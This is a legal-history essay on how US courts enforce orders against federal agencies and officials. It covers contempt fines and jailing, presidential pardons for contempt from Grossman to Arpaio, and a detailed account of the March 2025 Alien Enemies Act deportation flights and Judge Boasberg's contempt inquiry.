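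These searches would miss an older contempt finding if the judge wrote no opinion that reached Westlaw. Parrillo also left out bankruptcy cases and courts whose judges lack life tenure. Court records don't include threats that judges made in chambers or deals that lawyers made by telephone. The total of about eighty findings is therefore a minimum. But it includes findings for misconduct during a lawsuit, such as withholding documents, so it does not show that eighty agencies disobeyed a final ruling. The interviews make it unlikely that Parrillo overlooked a major confrontation.

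### Fines on agencies

Heavy fines can work well against other public bodies. When the city council of Yonkers, New York, refused to pass an ordinance required by a housing desegregation decree, a federal judge imposed fines that rose to $1 million a day. The city laid off 630 workers before the council gave in.

Parrillo found thirteen occasions on which judges tried to fine a federal agency or set a schedule of fines. Higher courts, or in one case a judicial panel that transfers related lawsuits, stopped nearly all the attempts that mattered. Three small fines survived, and none was appealed. In two of those cases, as far as the records show, the agency complied before it owed anything. In the third, a judge fined the health department $1,000 for the harm it caused by not paying benefits he had ordered it to pay.

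The main legal obstacle to fining an agency for contempt is sovereign immunity, which Roosevelt had planned to use against bondholders in 1935. In 1976 Congress consented to suits against the government seeking "relief other than money damages", which plainly covers injunctions. A fine that compensates a plaintiff looks a lot like damages, unlike a daily fine meant to force compliance. Government lawyers argue that immunity bars the daily fine too, because Congress never mentioned fines. Their opponents reply that an injunction is worth little without a penalty, and that judgments a court cannot enforce are only advisory.

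Judges have tried to avoid deciding whether immunity protects federal agencies from contempt fines. The Justice Department claimed immunity in fourteen of the cases Parrillo studied and avoided a fine in all of them. Courts accepted the claim in only four and relied on reasons specific to the case in the other ten.

One of those ten involved the White House. In 1993 Judge Charles Richey ruled that its rules for preserving emails were unlawful. The agencies did nothing to replace them until the plaintiffs asked for a contempt finding. Richey found the agencies in contempt and gave them a month before fines would begin at $50,000 a day. The fines would reach $200,000 a day in the third week, about a fifth of the combined daily budgets of the president's executive office and the National Archives. The D.C. Circuit suspended the fines six days before they were due to start. It then threw out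 the contempt finding because Richey had declared the old rules unlawful without expressly ordering new ones. This was a respectable reason, since injunctions have to be specific. But the National Security Council, one of the offices involved, later argued that the records law did not apply to it at all, and won in 1996.

The Army Corps of Engineers came even closer to being penalized. In July 2003 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered it to keep the Missouri River low from 15 July to 15 August to protect endangered species. The Corps replied that an injunction from Nebraska required it to keep enough water in the river for shipping. Kessler thought the Corps had caused the conflict by not mentioning the Endangered Species Act in that case, and she scheduled fines of $500,000 a day from 25 July.

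That Thursday, the transfer panel heard argument and within hours moved the case to Judge Paul Magnuson in Minnesota, who suspended the fines. An appeals court soon removed the conflict by keeping the Nebraska injunction on hold, but the Corps still did not lower the river. On 6 August it announced that it would lower it on 12 August, when the low-water period would be nearly over. Magnuson again refused to impose fines but reminded the Corps that Kessler's order bound it, and the Corps then complied. It never paid any fines, and the species lost most of the protection Kessler had ordered for that summer.

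Even if a fine survived an appeal, the agency might not have to pay it, because the government has a permanent fund for paying judgments against it. In 1990 the congressional auditors who then controlled payments from the fund decided that agencies had to pay punitive and coercive fines out of their own budgets. The Treasury took over in 1996, and Parrillo points out that a sympathetic president could press it to use the fund for these fines.

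### Penalties on individual officials

Punishing the person in charge avoids the problem of immunity. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that an order to a corporation is in effect an order to the people responsible for running it, and judges generally accept that the same is true of an agency and its head.

It is much harder to show that a particular official is to blame. A cabinet secretary may not know why an office several levels down has missed a deadline. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit overturned a $5,000 fine on the interior secretary because his subordinates' neglect had apparently caused the delay.

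Government lawyers have used this difficulty to their advantage, making two arguments that would leave judges almost nobody to punish if they accepted both. In 1997, opposing a fine on the health department, government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that courts could fine or jail the responsible official instead. About a decade later, other Justice Department lawyers argued that a judge should not threaten to jail an agency head, because the agency head did not really control what the agency did.

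Parrillo found only four cases in which a judge jailed a federal official for contempt or credibly threatened to. The best known, *Land v. Dollar*, involved a cabinet secretary. In the other three:

- A trial judge in 1955 handed the general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission to a marshal for refusing to disclose investigation files. An appeals judge stopped the imprisonment within hours, and the appeals court later removed the trial judge from the underlying case for bias.
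- In 2001 a trade court judge locked two Commerce Department lawyers in the courthouse for about four hours because they would not name the officials behind an appeal he considered frivolous. A higher court ended the proceeding. The judge petitioned the Supreme Court himself, lost, and withdrew from the case.
- In 2008 a Montana judge asked for argument on whether to jail the official in charge of the Forest Service, which had missed several deadlines for studying its fire retardants. The agency finished the study before the hearing.

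Parrillo found no suggestion in any case since the Civil War that a president might call off the marshals, as Lincoln did with a deputy marshal in 1861.

Fines on officials have been just as rare. In eight cases after 1945, judges fined officials who had disobeyed a court because of agency policy or a superior's decision. Only three of these fines stood against an agency that was really resisting, and the largest was worth about $6,500 in 2017 money. In one of the three, a court fined an official $500 in 1964 for withholding information, even though the head of his agency had instructed him to do so, and the government reimbursed him.

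In 1996, a judge in Washington state held an official of the Bureau of Indian Affairs in contempt for departing from court-ordered procedures for deciding whether to recognise a tribe, and barred him from any further dealings with the tribe. Nobody appealed, but Parrillo doubts that the contempt statute allows such a ban, because it mentions only fines and imprisonment.

### Secretary Sawyer and the Dollar shares

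Charles Sawyer came within two days of jail in May 1951, a year before he returned the steel mills. The dispute began during the Depression, when Dollar Steamship Lines, one of the country's largest shipping firms, owed the government more than $7 million. R. Stanley Dollar and his relatives turned over their majority shareholding to the U.S. Maritime Commission, which released them from liability for the debt. The company recovered during the Second World War and repaid what it owed. In 1945 the Dollars sued to get their shares back, arguing that they had only pledged the stock as security, while the commission said it owned the shares outright.

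The Dollars sued the commissioners personally, under an old rule that lets an owner recover property from officials who hold it unlawfully. The Supreme Court allowed the suit in 1947 but remarked that a judgment against the officials would not bind the United States. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Dollars in 1950. That autumn a reorganisation abolished the commission and left Sawyer in possession of the shares. President Truman told him to take all appropriate action to keep the company. The administration said the family would mismanage the company, while others suspected Truman of protecting friends in its management.

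The Supreme Court declined to review the case in November 1950. On 12 March 1951 it also declined to review an order that Sawyer give the Dollars "effective possession" of the shares. Four days later the trial court told him to endorse the certificates and have the company record the transfer. On the Justice Department's advice, Sawyer delivered the certificates without endorsing them. On 19 March his officials went to the shareholders' meeting, persuaded the managers not to record the transfer, and voted the shares against the Dollars. These steps evaded the court orders by leaving the government in control of the company even though the family held the certificates.

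The Justice Department had meanwhile filed a new suit in San Francisco, hours after the Supreme Court's refusal on 12 March. It sued in the name of the United States but made largely the same claim that the commissioners had already lost. On 6 April the San Francisco court barred Sawyer from transferring the shares. He could now say that he was under conflicting orders, although the government had itself requested the San Francisco order and could easily have had it lifted.

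On 18 May the D.C. Circuit held Sawyer and several senior officials in civil contempt and gave them until three o'clock on 24 May to hand over the shares or go to jail until they did. The government argued that federal officials were immune from contempt, partly because Sawyer and the others had been obeying their superiors, including the president. Captain Little's similar argument had failed in 1804, and the judges rejected this one too. Newspapers disagreed about whether Sawyer intended to comply or go to jail.

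On 22 May Chief Justice Fred Vinson suspended the penalty because, if the officials complied under threat of jail, the Supreme Court might lose the chance to decide the government's appeals. On 4 June the Court left the suspension in place and agreed to hear those appeals. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, writing that "it is the Court that is now on trial." He noted that the Court had already refused to review the basic orders, so the appeals judges had every reason to think it expected the orders to be enforced. He also recalled that in 1947 the Court had supported the government's demand for complete obedience from the mine workers' union, and a $2.8 million fine to enforce it.

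By January 1952 the Justice Department had narrowed its argument to a claim that officials who acted on the attorney general's legal advice were immune until a court finally overruled that advice. Even this would have allowed an attorney general, whom the president can dismiss, to shield an official from contempt by writing him an opinion. The Court never ruled on the claim. In June 1952 the Dollars agreed to auction the shares they had won and split the proceeds equally with the government.

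Parrillo writes that no president since the nineteenth century has broken the norm against defying federal court orders. *Land v. Dollar* is consistent with that claim only because the Truman administration never admitted to disobeying. Its officials kept control of the shipping company in dispute for more than a year after the final order to give it up, and got a better settlement as a result.

### Cobell v. Norton

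A trial judge and an appeals court clashed again over money that the government held for Native Americans. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the Interior Department in 1996 because it could not account for the income from land it held in trust for individual owners. In 1999 Judge Royce Lamberth held Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt and Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin in civil contempt after their departments failed to produce records as he had ordered. He held Babbitt's successor, Gale Norton, in contempt in 2002.

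The D.C. Circuit overturned the contempt finding against Norton in 2003. Lamberth had ordered the department to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the contempt proceedings, but the appeals judges held that such an award "cannot be considered relief for the underlying contempt", as Parrillo quotes them. Because Lamberth's order neither compelled compliance nor compensated the account holders, the judges treated the contempt as criminal, and Norton could not be criminally liable for what had happened under Babbitt. The appeals court removed Lamberth from the case in 2006, and the government settled it in 2009 for $3.4 billion.

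The law professor Richard Pierce called his article about the litigation "Judge Lamberth's Reign of Terror at the Department of Interior". Appeals judges may have had a milder version of the same worry. In a Jotwell review of Parrillo's study, Edward Rubin suggests that they scrutinise contempt penalties so closely because a trial judge who has dealt with an agency for years may have become angry with it. Appeals judges normally defer to a trial judge's closer knowledge of a case, but here they seem to treat it as a reason for distrust, even though a judge who has heard an agency's excuses for years is also best able to recognise a new one.

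### Unwilling or unable

Most agencies that miss a court's deadline have a better excuse than Sawyer, who only had to sign some certificates. For *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders*, Parrillo (2019) read filings from about 200 of the roughly 1,400 suits in which a judge considered contempt but did not find it. Nearly all the filings date from 2000 to 2015 because the database held few earlier documents.

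Compliance problems were most common when a court ordered an agency to do something, such as write a regulation or release records. The agency might lack the money, staff or scientific information to do the job properly, or might have to neglect another task required by law. A judge cannot hold anyone in contempt for failing to do the impossible, and an agency that has made every reasonable effort generally has a defence. Whether it has made that effort depends on how it uses its staff, what else it has to do, how much it still needs to learn, and what political pressure it is under. The agency knows these things, but the judge mostly does not, because courts seldom let plaintiffs search an agency's internal files.

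Judges therefore tend to grant more time, sometimes years. Judge Jack Weinstein needed six years of revised orders to get the health department to send Medicare patients clearer notices when it denied them benefits. He said afterwards that there is almost always stonewalling in such cases. Testimony at the Forest Service hearing in 2008 suggested other reasons for delay. The judge had laid out evidence of bad faith, but officials testified that they had misunderstood one another and underestimated the work, and that nobody had refused them resources or discouraged them from complying. If that was true, threatening to jail the man in charge probably had little effect on the timing.

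An official's conduct can show whether the difficulty is real. Kessler noticed that the Corps asked the Nebraska court to change its injunction only after the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend hers, eight days after she issued it. An agency anxious to obey both courts would have asked at once. A judge can also demand progress reports or make a senior official testify. Parrillo treats this as both a source of information and a mild penalty, since it forces the agency's leaders to pay attention to the order.

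### Why officials feared a finding

Officials seem to have worried about contempt even though they knew of few, if any, colleagues who had been punished for it. A 1985 report on the Environmental Protection Agency, which Parrillo quotes, found that the agency's senior managers took the threat "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real". Parrillo gives many examples of agencies that had been delaying but moved quickly once a plaintiff asked for a contempt finding.

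His explanation is that federal officials live among people who expect them to obey courts, so a judge who publicly declares that an official has disobeyed damages that official's reputation. Justice Department lawyers feel this especially strongly because they represent most agencies in court and depend on judges believing them. Even when they argued that a court had no power to fine an agency, they acknowledged that the agency had to obey and insisted that it was trying.

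This evidence shows that officials disliked contempt findings, but it does not show that shame made them comply. An agency that complies after a contempt motion may have been about to comply anyway, or may want to avoid tighter deadlines. Its head may also be acting out of fear of jail rather than shame, even though jail is unlikely. Parrillo himself thinks judges have reason to leave the possibility of jail open, because people tend to give too much weight to remote but dramatic dangers.

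Parrillo also recognises that the stigma depends on contempt being rare. If judges made many contempt findings, officials might conclude that disobedience was normal, and he suspects that judges sometimes hold back for this reason. Some officials have cared more about their standing in a scientific profession than about lawyers' opinions, and have accepted a contempt finding to protect it. Parrillo warned in 2018 that members of a polarised party might also refuse to see disgrace in a finding against one of their own.

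### When superiors reward resistance

Sawyer's career is an early test of whether shame makes an official comply with a court when his superior wants him to resist. A court publicly held him in contempt in May 1951, and he still did not hand over the Dollar shares. The contempt finding did him no obvious harm with Truman, who put him in charge of the steel industry eleven months later. Sawyer promptly gave back the mills in June 1952, but he was again doing what the president wanted.

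Rubin doubted in 2018 that the norm of obedience constrained President Trump much, and thought Trump saw himself as outside it. A Cato Institute commentary, written as judges considered contempt over deportations in 2025, describes the second Trump administration's appointees as practically immune to shame and argues that their supporters regard defiance of judges as toughness. An official in that position might gain more than he loses from a contempt finding.

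The same commentary notes, however, that the administration was quietly obeying orders on subjects its supporters cared less about. In July 2025 a senior Justice Department official insisted that the administration had "always complied with all court orders". Baude and colleagues consider this a gross overstatement, but also a sign that the government still accepts that open defiance is wrong. The sign is weak, because an official who felt no shame would also have good tactical reasons to say this. Shame probably has more effect on the department's career lawyers, who will need judges to trust them after the president has left office, but a president can replace a lawyer who becomes too uncomfortable to continue.

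Baude and his co-authors think judges have more options than they may realise, but decline to say which is best. A judge has to decide whether to insist on full compliance or tolerate some resistance, and even cover it up. She must also decide whether to consider the executive's likely reaction or rule as if it will obey. They worry a firm response could start a fight that the courts would lose, and a soft one could lead officials to believe that contempt carries no penalty. Other law professors reject the premise. Ilan Wurman, whom they cite, wrote in 2025 that Trump's lawyers had sometimes approached the line without crossing it, and Adrian Vermeule argued that it was not Trump who was defying the Supreme Court.

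A formal contempt finding could at least help settle that disagreement. The Cato commentary argues that most people cannot tell from the lawyers' quarrels whether the government has disobeyed, and that a careful finding, especially one that survives an appeal, would tell them. Parrillo favored restraint because frequent findings could weaken the public's belief that officials nearly always obey. That was a good reason in 2018, but it is much less persuasive when disobedience is already in the news and the public no longer holds that belief.

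## Pardons for contempt of court, 1925 to the present

A president who wants an official to disobey a court can offer to pardon him afterwards. A pardon cancels the punishment for criminal contempt, but it does not affect civil contempt, which compels compliance or compensates the person harmed. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 1925, in a case about a Chicago liquor seller. Presidents have had little occasion to pardon their own officials for contempt because courts have virtually never punished one for criminal contempt over an order disobeyed outside the courtroom, as Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry* (2026) notes.

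### Philip Grossman's year in jail

In November 1920, during Prohibition, the government sued Philip Grossman for selling liquor at his place of business. Two days later, a judge issued a temporary injunction. Grossman kept selling liquor, and the court sentenced him to a year in the Chicago House of Correction and a $1,000 fine for criminal contempt. In December 1923, President Calvin Coolidge cancelled the prison term on condition that Grossman pay the fine. Grossman paid and was released, but in May 1924 the trial court jailed him again, ruling that a president could not pardon contempt.

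The Justice Department argued both sides in the Supreme Court. It hired special counsel to defend the imprisonment, while the attorney general defended the pardon. The Constitution lets a president pardon "Offences against the United States", and the special counsel said this meant crimes that Congress had defined and juries tried, whereas judges punished contempt on their own authority without a jury. The special counsel also argued that English kings had pardoned contempts only because English judges were the king's agents.

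In *Ex parte Grossman* (1925), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in favor of Grossman. He reasoned that the framers had grown up with English common law and used its terms, so "pardon" meant what an English lawyer of the time would have understood by it. English kings had always pardoned contempts, and they continued to do so after the courts became independent of them.

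Taft had little difficulty reading the pardon clause to cover contempt of court. Early drafts of the clause mentioned only reprieves and pardons. A committee on style added "for offences against the United States" in September 1787, and Taft presumed that it meant to exclude offences against the individual states. Nobody seems to have recorded the committee's reasons, but its members seem unlikely to have narrowed the power without telling anyone. Taft also thought that a deliberate attempt to defeat a federal court's decree was an offence against the United States in the ordinary sense of the words. Presidents had pardoned contempts 27 times in the previous 85 years.

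### Could a president disable the courts?

The special counsel warned that a president with the power to pardon contempt could destroy the courts' independence. Taft replied that no branch was fully independent, since presidents can veto laws, Congress can remove judges, and the Senate can refuse to confirm appointments. He accepted that wholesale pardons for contempt would embarrass the courts, but doubted they would do much more damage than wholesale pardons for other crimes. If one could imagine a president who would paralyse the courts that way, he asked, "why not a President ordering a general jail delivery?"

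Taft considered whether a president might pardon one contempt after another to keep a court from enforcing its orders. He called this too improbable to support an argument and said the remedy would be impeachment. He also saw a special reason for mercy in contempt cases, because a judge who feels insulted may decide the offender's guilt without a jury.

Taft's comparison with emptying the jails is weaker than he suggested, because a president gains little by freeing burglars but can keep a policy in effect by pardoning an official who disobeys an order against it. Taft was thinking about liquor sellers and hostile neighbourhoods, not a cabinet secretary who ignores an injunction at the president's request. But his arguments from English practice and the text of the pardon clause do not depend on who committed the contempt, so a court that wanted an exception for federal officials would have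 to base it on another part of the Constitution.

### What a pardon removes

Taft set two limits. A president can pardon only a contempt that is "fully completed", and a pardon cannot interfere with measures that force someone to respect another person's rights. He took these limits and the reason for them from English law. A criminal contempt sanction punishes a wrong against the public, which the president may forgive on the public's behalf, but a civil sanction benefits the other party to the lawsuit, and the president cannot give that benefit away. Either kind of contempt can lead to a fine or jail, so courts distinguish them by the purpose of the sanction.

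Suppose a judge orders a warden to release a prisoner on 1 June, and the warden ignores the order. On 10 June the judge finds him in civil contempt, fines him $1,000 for each further day he holds the prisoner, and orders him to pay the prisoner's $8,000 in costs. The warden releases the prisoner after twenty days, owing $20,000 in daily fines. That autumn a court convicts him of criminal contempt for ignoring the order and sentences him to sixty days in jail and a $5,000 fine, and the president then pardons him.

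- The sixty days and the $5,000 fine disappear, because both punish past disobedience.
- The warden still owes the prisoner $8,000. In Grossman's case even the attorney general, who was arguing for a broad power, accepted that a president could not cancel a fine payable to a private party.
- The $20,000 probably survives too, since the judge imposed it to make the warden comply. It is the most debatable item, because the money goes to the government and can no longer force anyone to do anything.

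A pardon on 15 June would have covered the warden's disobedience up to that day, and he would have needed another if he disobeyed the next day. It would not have stopped the daily fine or given him permission to keep the cell locked. The appeals courts might have helped him more, because they rarely uphold such fines.

### The sheriff of Maricopa County

Joe Arpaio was the elected sheriff of Maricopa County, Arizona, from 1993 to 2016. In 2007 Hispanic residents sued him, alleging that his officers stopped drivers because of their ethnicity. Judge Bybee (2020) described what followed in *United States v. Arpaio*. In 2011 Judge Murray Snow ordered the sheriff's office to stop detaining people merely because it knew or believed that they were in the country unlawfully. After long hearings, Snow found in 2016 that Arpaio had "intentionally disobeyed" the order to gain publicity and campaign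 donations. Arpaio conceded that he was liable for civil contempt.

Snow referred the criminal charge to another judge, Susan Bolton, who asked the Justice Department to prosecute it. The department agreed, and in July 2017 Bolton found Arpaio guilty after a five-day trial without a jury. She set sentencing for October. On 25 August President Trump pardoned him for the contempt and for any other contempt offences that "might arise, or be charged" in connection with the residents' lawsuit.

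Arpaio asked Bolton to end the case and erase the guilty verdict. She dismissed the charge permanently but kept the verdict, writing that the pardon had spared him punishment but did not "revise the historical facts of this case". The Justice Department, which had won the verdict, now said she should have erased it.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for Arizona and other western states, appointed a private lawyer to defend Bolton's decision because the government no longer would. Judge Tallman dissented from that order, *United States v. Arpaio* (2018). The majority explained that without the appointment, the judges hearing the appeal would not get a full argument for Bolton's side, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court allows special prosecutor for Joe Arpaio contempt verdict* (2018).

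In February 2020 the Ninth Circuit let the verdict stand, ruling that it had no legal effect. A federal criminal judgment becomes final only at sentencing, and Arpaio was never sentenced. The only final judgment was the dismissal, which contradicted the verdict. Bybee concluded that no court could use the verdict to lengthen a later sentence or to settle an issue against Arpaio in a civil suit, and that the government could not try him again. Arpaio's lawyer had already said that he wanted nothing more if the judges took this view. The verdict therefore remains on the record as Bolton's account of what Arpaio did.

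### Why the challenges to the pardon failed

Several groups asked the courts to hold the pardon invalid. According to the ABA Journal, Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, and two others told Bolton that contempt was not an "offense against the United States". The Supreme Court had rejected that argument in Taft's 1925 opinion. Bolton, a trial judge bound by that decision, upheld the pardon.

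Free Speech For People's *United States v. Arpaio* records another argument, based on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The injunction protected residents' constitutional rights against a public official, and on this view a president who pardons the official leaves residents without a court that can protect them. In Grossman's case, by contrast, the government was trying to close an illegal bar. Shahrasbi (2020), in a law review note, also argued that the contempt power is inherent in the federal courts and that a pardon may not make it "practically inoperative".

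Both arguments are weaker because the courts could still use civil contempt. Trump had not lifted Snow's injunction or his civil findings, and Snow could keep enforcing his orders against the sheriff's office. The due process argument would be stronger if an official had done irreversible harm and criminal contempt were the only sanction left.

The challengers also lacked a suitable case. Arpaio's opponent in the prosecution was the government, which supported him. The Ninth Circuit appointed a lawyer to defend Bolton's refusal to erase the verdict, but not to challenge the pardon, and its 2020 opinion did not address whether the pardon was valid. A brief published by the ACLU had more success arguing, more narrowly, that a pardon did not justify erasing the trial court's orders.

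### Prosecuting contempt without the Justice Department

Under Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, if the government declines a judge's request to prosecute criminal contempt, the judge "must appoint another attorney", who may be in private practice. The Ninth Circuit cited this rule when it appointed a lawyer in Arpaio's case.

The rule matters most when the accused works for the executive. Baude and colleagues call it "fanciful" to expect a government united in defiance to prosecute its own official. The dispute over the deportation flights of March 2025 was still before the D.C. Circuit in September 2026. A senior Justice Department official told the court that month that the trial judge should refer the former homeland security secretary for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. Such a referral would normally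 go to the Justice Department.

In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed judges to appoint private prosecutors for contempt. The main reason is that a court could not protect its authority if the executive could veto every prosecution. Critics answer that the Constitution gives the executive the power to prosecute, and that a judge should not choose the prosecutor in a dispute over her own order. Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh repeated this criticism in 2023, when the Court declined to hear an appeal by Steven Donziger, a lawyer whom a private prosecutor had tried for contempt. The 1987 decision still stands, but an official facing such a prosecutor would challenge it.

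A private prosecutor gets around the Justice Department's refusal to bring charges but can do nothing about a pardon. Even if the prosecutor's appointment survived, the president could pardon the official the day after the judge made it.

### Pardons before charges, and promises before the act

Taft wrote that a president may pardon an offence before, during or after trial, and may pardon whole classes of people at once. An "advance pardon" here means one granted after the act but before any charge. President Biden issued several at the end of his term, including one for Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. Richer (2025) reported in *Trump pardons Giuliani, Mark Meadows, others* that Trump had pardoned his former lawyer, his former chief of staff and others accused of backing his efforts to overturn the 2020 election.

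A president cannot pardon contempt of court before it occurs. He can promise a pardon, but the promise does not bind him, and an official who relies on it risks finding that the president has left office or is no longer willing to grant it.

No pardon, or specific promise of one, is publicly known for a federal official facing contempt proceedings in 2025 or 2026. Trump has made general promises, telling aides that he would pardon "everyone who has come within 200 feet of the Oval", according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in To Vima as *Trump promises mass pardons to staff before leaving office*. He raised the subject especially when staff worried about prosecution or congressional investigations. The Journal's sources knew of no offer to a particular person for a particular act. During his first term, he mused to immigration officials that he would pardon them if they had border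 agents physically turn migrants away, but former officials did not think he meant it.

The White House press secretary responded that the newspaper should learn to take a joke, but that the president's pardon power was "absolute". In fact, the power does not cover civil contempt, impeachment or state crimes. Still, even a vague promise of a pardon may influence an official. Liz Oyer, a former Justice Department pardon attorney whom the administration had fired, thought such talk could encourage officials to act more aggressively. Some aides believed Trump was serious, partly because he often jokes about things he later does.

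A president who traded a pardon for an official's disobedience would now be very hard to prosecute. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity for using powers that belong to him alone, and it treated pardoning as one of them. It also held that courts may not examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. Because the case was about prosecuting a president, it did not settle whether a corrupt pardon is valid, but it gives judges another reason not to ask why he granted one. The immunity does not cover the official, though the president could also pardon him for his part in the trade.

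### When the forbidden act is over

Civil contempt can compel an official only if he can still do something to comply. Grossman had already sold the drinks when the court punished him, and no daily fine could have undone the sales. If the warden has put his prisoner on a plane to another country, a judge can order him to ask for the man back, say who authorised the flight and hand over the records. She can fine him until he complies, and a pardon would not stop the fines. But she cannot make a foreign government release the man, and the warden has a defence if he has honestly tried everything in his power.

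Immigration authorities recently rearrested a man they had released under a court order, then repeatedly failed to give a federal judge in Pennsylvania information about the arrest. Boyle (2026), in *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*, reported in October that the judge had held three senior administration officials in civil contempt. Although the arrest was over, the officials could still answer the judge's questions.

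A judge can also order compensation, the civil remedy best suited to an irreversible act. The deported prisoner might recover his lost wages and legal costs, and no president could cancel the debt. But the agency may claim sovereign immunity, and proving that the warden was personally responsible could take years if someone in Washington made the decision.

An official who expects a pardon therefore has a reason to finish the transfer quickly. If he is still holding the prisoner when the judge finds him in contempt, daily fines begin and the president cannot stop them. If the prisoner's plane has already landed, the most serious penalty left is a criminal sentence, which the president can remove.

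## The deportation flights of March 2025

Shortly after midnight on 16 March 2025, American officials handed more than 100 Venezuelan men to the government of El Salvador, which locked them in a prison for suspected terrorists. About five hours earlier, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington had told the US government to bring them back. The US government says it complied, arguing that the written version of his order did not cover men who had already left the United States. An appeals court has twice ruled for the government in the case, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, each time by two votes to one, but there is no final ruling on whether anyone disobeyed the order.

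Boasberg found in April 2025 that officials had probably committed contempt, but the appeals court set his findings aside. Judge J. Michelle Childs's dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *In re Trump* (2026) is now the fullest account of the day in a court record. It draws on the hearing transcript, the docket and officials' sworn statements.

### The proclamation and the Friday meeting

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign government carries out an "invasion or predatory incursion". On Friday 14 March President Trump signed a proclamation stating that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. He ordered the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to remove the gang's members. The act requires a public proclamation, but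 the White House did not publish this one until 3.53 on Saturday afternoon.

Earlier in March, immigration officials had moved Venezuelans to south Texas from as far away as California and New York. Many learned during the move that the government now considered them gang members. On Saturday morning, guards woke detainees, shackled them and drove them to an airfield near the Mexican border. The government had not yet published the document that supposedly authorised this.

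Justice Department lawyers met on the Friday before the flights to prepare for lawsuits. Erez Reuveni, a career lawyer in the department's immigration litigation office, described the meeting in a whistleblower complaint in June 2025, after the department had fired him over another deportation case. He said that Emil Bove, then the principal aide to the deputy attorney general, insisted that the planes had to leave no matter what. According to Reuveni, Bove added that if a court tried to stop the flights, the department might have to tell the court off in obscene terms and ignore its order.

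Bove, by then a nominee for a federal appeals court, told senators that he had never advised a Justice Department lawyer to violate a court order and that he did not recall using the obscenity. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche, who said he had been at the meeting, denied that anyone had suggested disobeying a court. These men have not been questioned about the meeting before a judge, so Reuveni's account remains an allegation. The emails Reuveni sent that Saturday evening are better evidence, because he wrote them before he had any quarrel with the department.

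### Saturday, 15 March

Lawyers for five detainees heard rumours of the flights and sued at 1.12 a.m., Washington time. At 9.40 a.m. Boasberg, who could not reach the government's lawyers, ordered officials not to remove those five "from the United States" for fourteen days. Officials took the five men off the planes and left everybody else aboard.

The detainees' lawyers then asked Boasberg to protect everyone covered by the proclamation. The government wanted to wait until Monday, but he set a video hearing for five that afternoon. At about 4:15 p.m. the detainees' lawyers told the court they believed two flights would leave Texas that day, and the government did not respond.

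- 5.00 p.m. Boasberg asked Drew Ensign, a senior Justice Department lawyer, whether the government planned any deportations under the proclamation in the next 24 or 48 hours. Ensign replied, "I don't know the answer to that question", and offered to find out.
- 5.22 p.m. Boasberg adjourned so that he could.
- 5.25 p.m. The first plane left Texas. A second followed at about 5.45.
- 6.00 p.m. Ensign reported that his clients had raised national security concerns and that he had no details. He repeated this when Boasberg questioned him in private. The detainees' lawyers said that two flights had already left, and the government did not dispute it.
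- 6.45 p.m. Boasberg barred the removal of everyone in American custody under the proclamation. He told Ensign to inform his clients immediately that any plane that "is in the air needs to be returned to the United States". He left the method to the government, which could turn a plane around or keep the passengers on board.
- 6.53 p.m. The hearing ended.
- 7.25 p.m. Boasberg's written order appeared on the court's docket. It barred the government "from removing members of such class" for fourteen days and did not mention the planes.
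- 7.36 p.m. A third plane took off. The government later swore that everyone on it was deportable under ordinary immigration law.

The first two planes stopped for several hours at a military base in Honduras on their way to El Salvador, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025). They reached El Salvador just after midnight. Hundreds of security troops in combat gear were waiting, and buses took the men to the prison. El Salvador refused to accept the women on the flights and one Nicaraguan man, and American officials flew them home.

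The take-offs did not violate any order, because the only one in force at 5.45 protected five men who were not on board. But the government's later defence depended almost entirely on the timing. If the planes had still been in Texas at 6.45, flying the men out would have been forbidden on any reading of the word "removing". Because the planes had already crossed the border, lawyers could dispute whether the government still had anything to obey.

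Boasberg wrote in his April opinion, since set aside, that sending off the planes during the hearing suggested an attempt to evade an injunction. That inference is natural, since a plane took off three minutes into a recess. It remains unconfirmed, because the sworn statements officials later gave him concern the handover in El Salvador rather than the departure from Texas. Whoever told the pilots to go may not have been following the hearing.

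Haste explains the handover much less well. While the planes were on the ground in Honduras, the men were still in American custody, and senior officials had time to take legal advice and did so.

### Who advised Noem

Several government lawyers were watching the hearing by video. At 6.48 p.m., three minutes after Boasberg spoke, Reuveni emailed the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies that the judge had "specifically ordered us" not to remove anyone in the group and to return anyone in the air. He wrote again at 7.04, and at 7.18 he asked them to confirm that nobody would leave the planes on landing unless they had a separate deportation order, which he said was urgent "to avoid contempt". The emails appear in a Just Security analysis by Marty Lederman, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department and is severely critical of its conduct.

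Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem received different advice. According to the sworn statements described in the D.C. Circuit dissent, it passed through three lawyers:

- Bove said that he knew of Boasberg's spoken statements and his orders, and gave legal advice about the transfer of custody.
- Blanche said that he and Bove advised Noem through Joseph Mazzara, the acting general counsel of her department.
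- Mazzara said that he advised her, before she decided, on whether it was legal to continue with the transfer.
- Noem said that she made the decision after receiving this advice.

None of them disclosed what the advice was, because the government claims it is privileged. Lederman infers that Blanche and Bove told Mazzara that the men had already been "removed" before the written order appeared, the same defense of the handover that the department gave in court two days later. He is probably right, since it is hard to see what other advice would have let Noem go ahead.

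Reuveni learned about the contrary advice at around midnight, as the planes were arriving. At 8.07 on Sunday morning, when the men were already in prison, he was still reminding Homeland Security not to let anyone covered by the proclamation off the planes. He also asked whether "conversations on these issues are occurring at a higher level".

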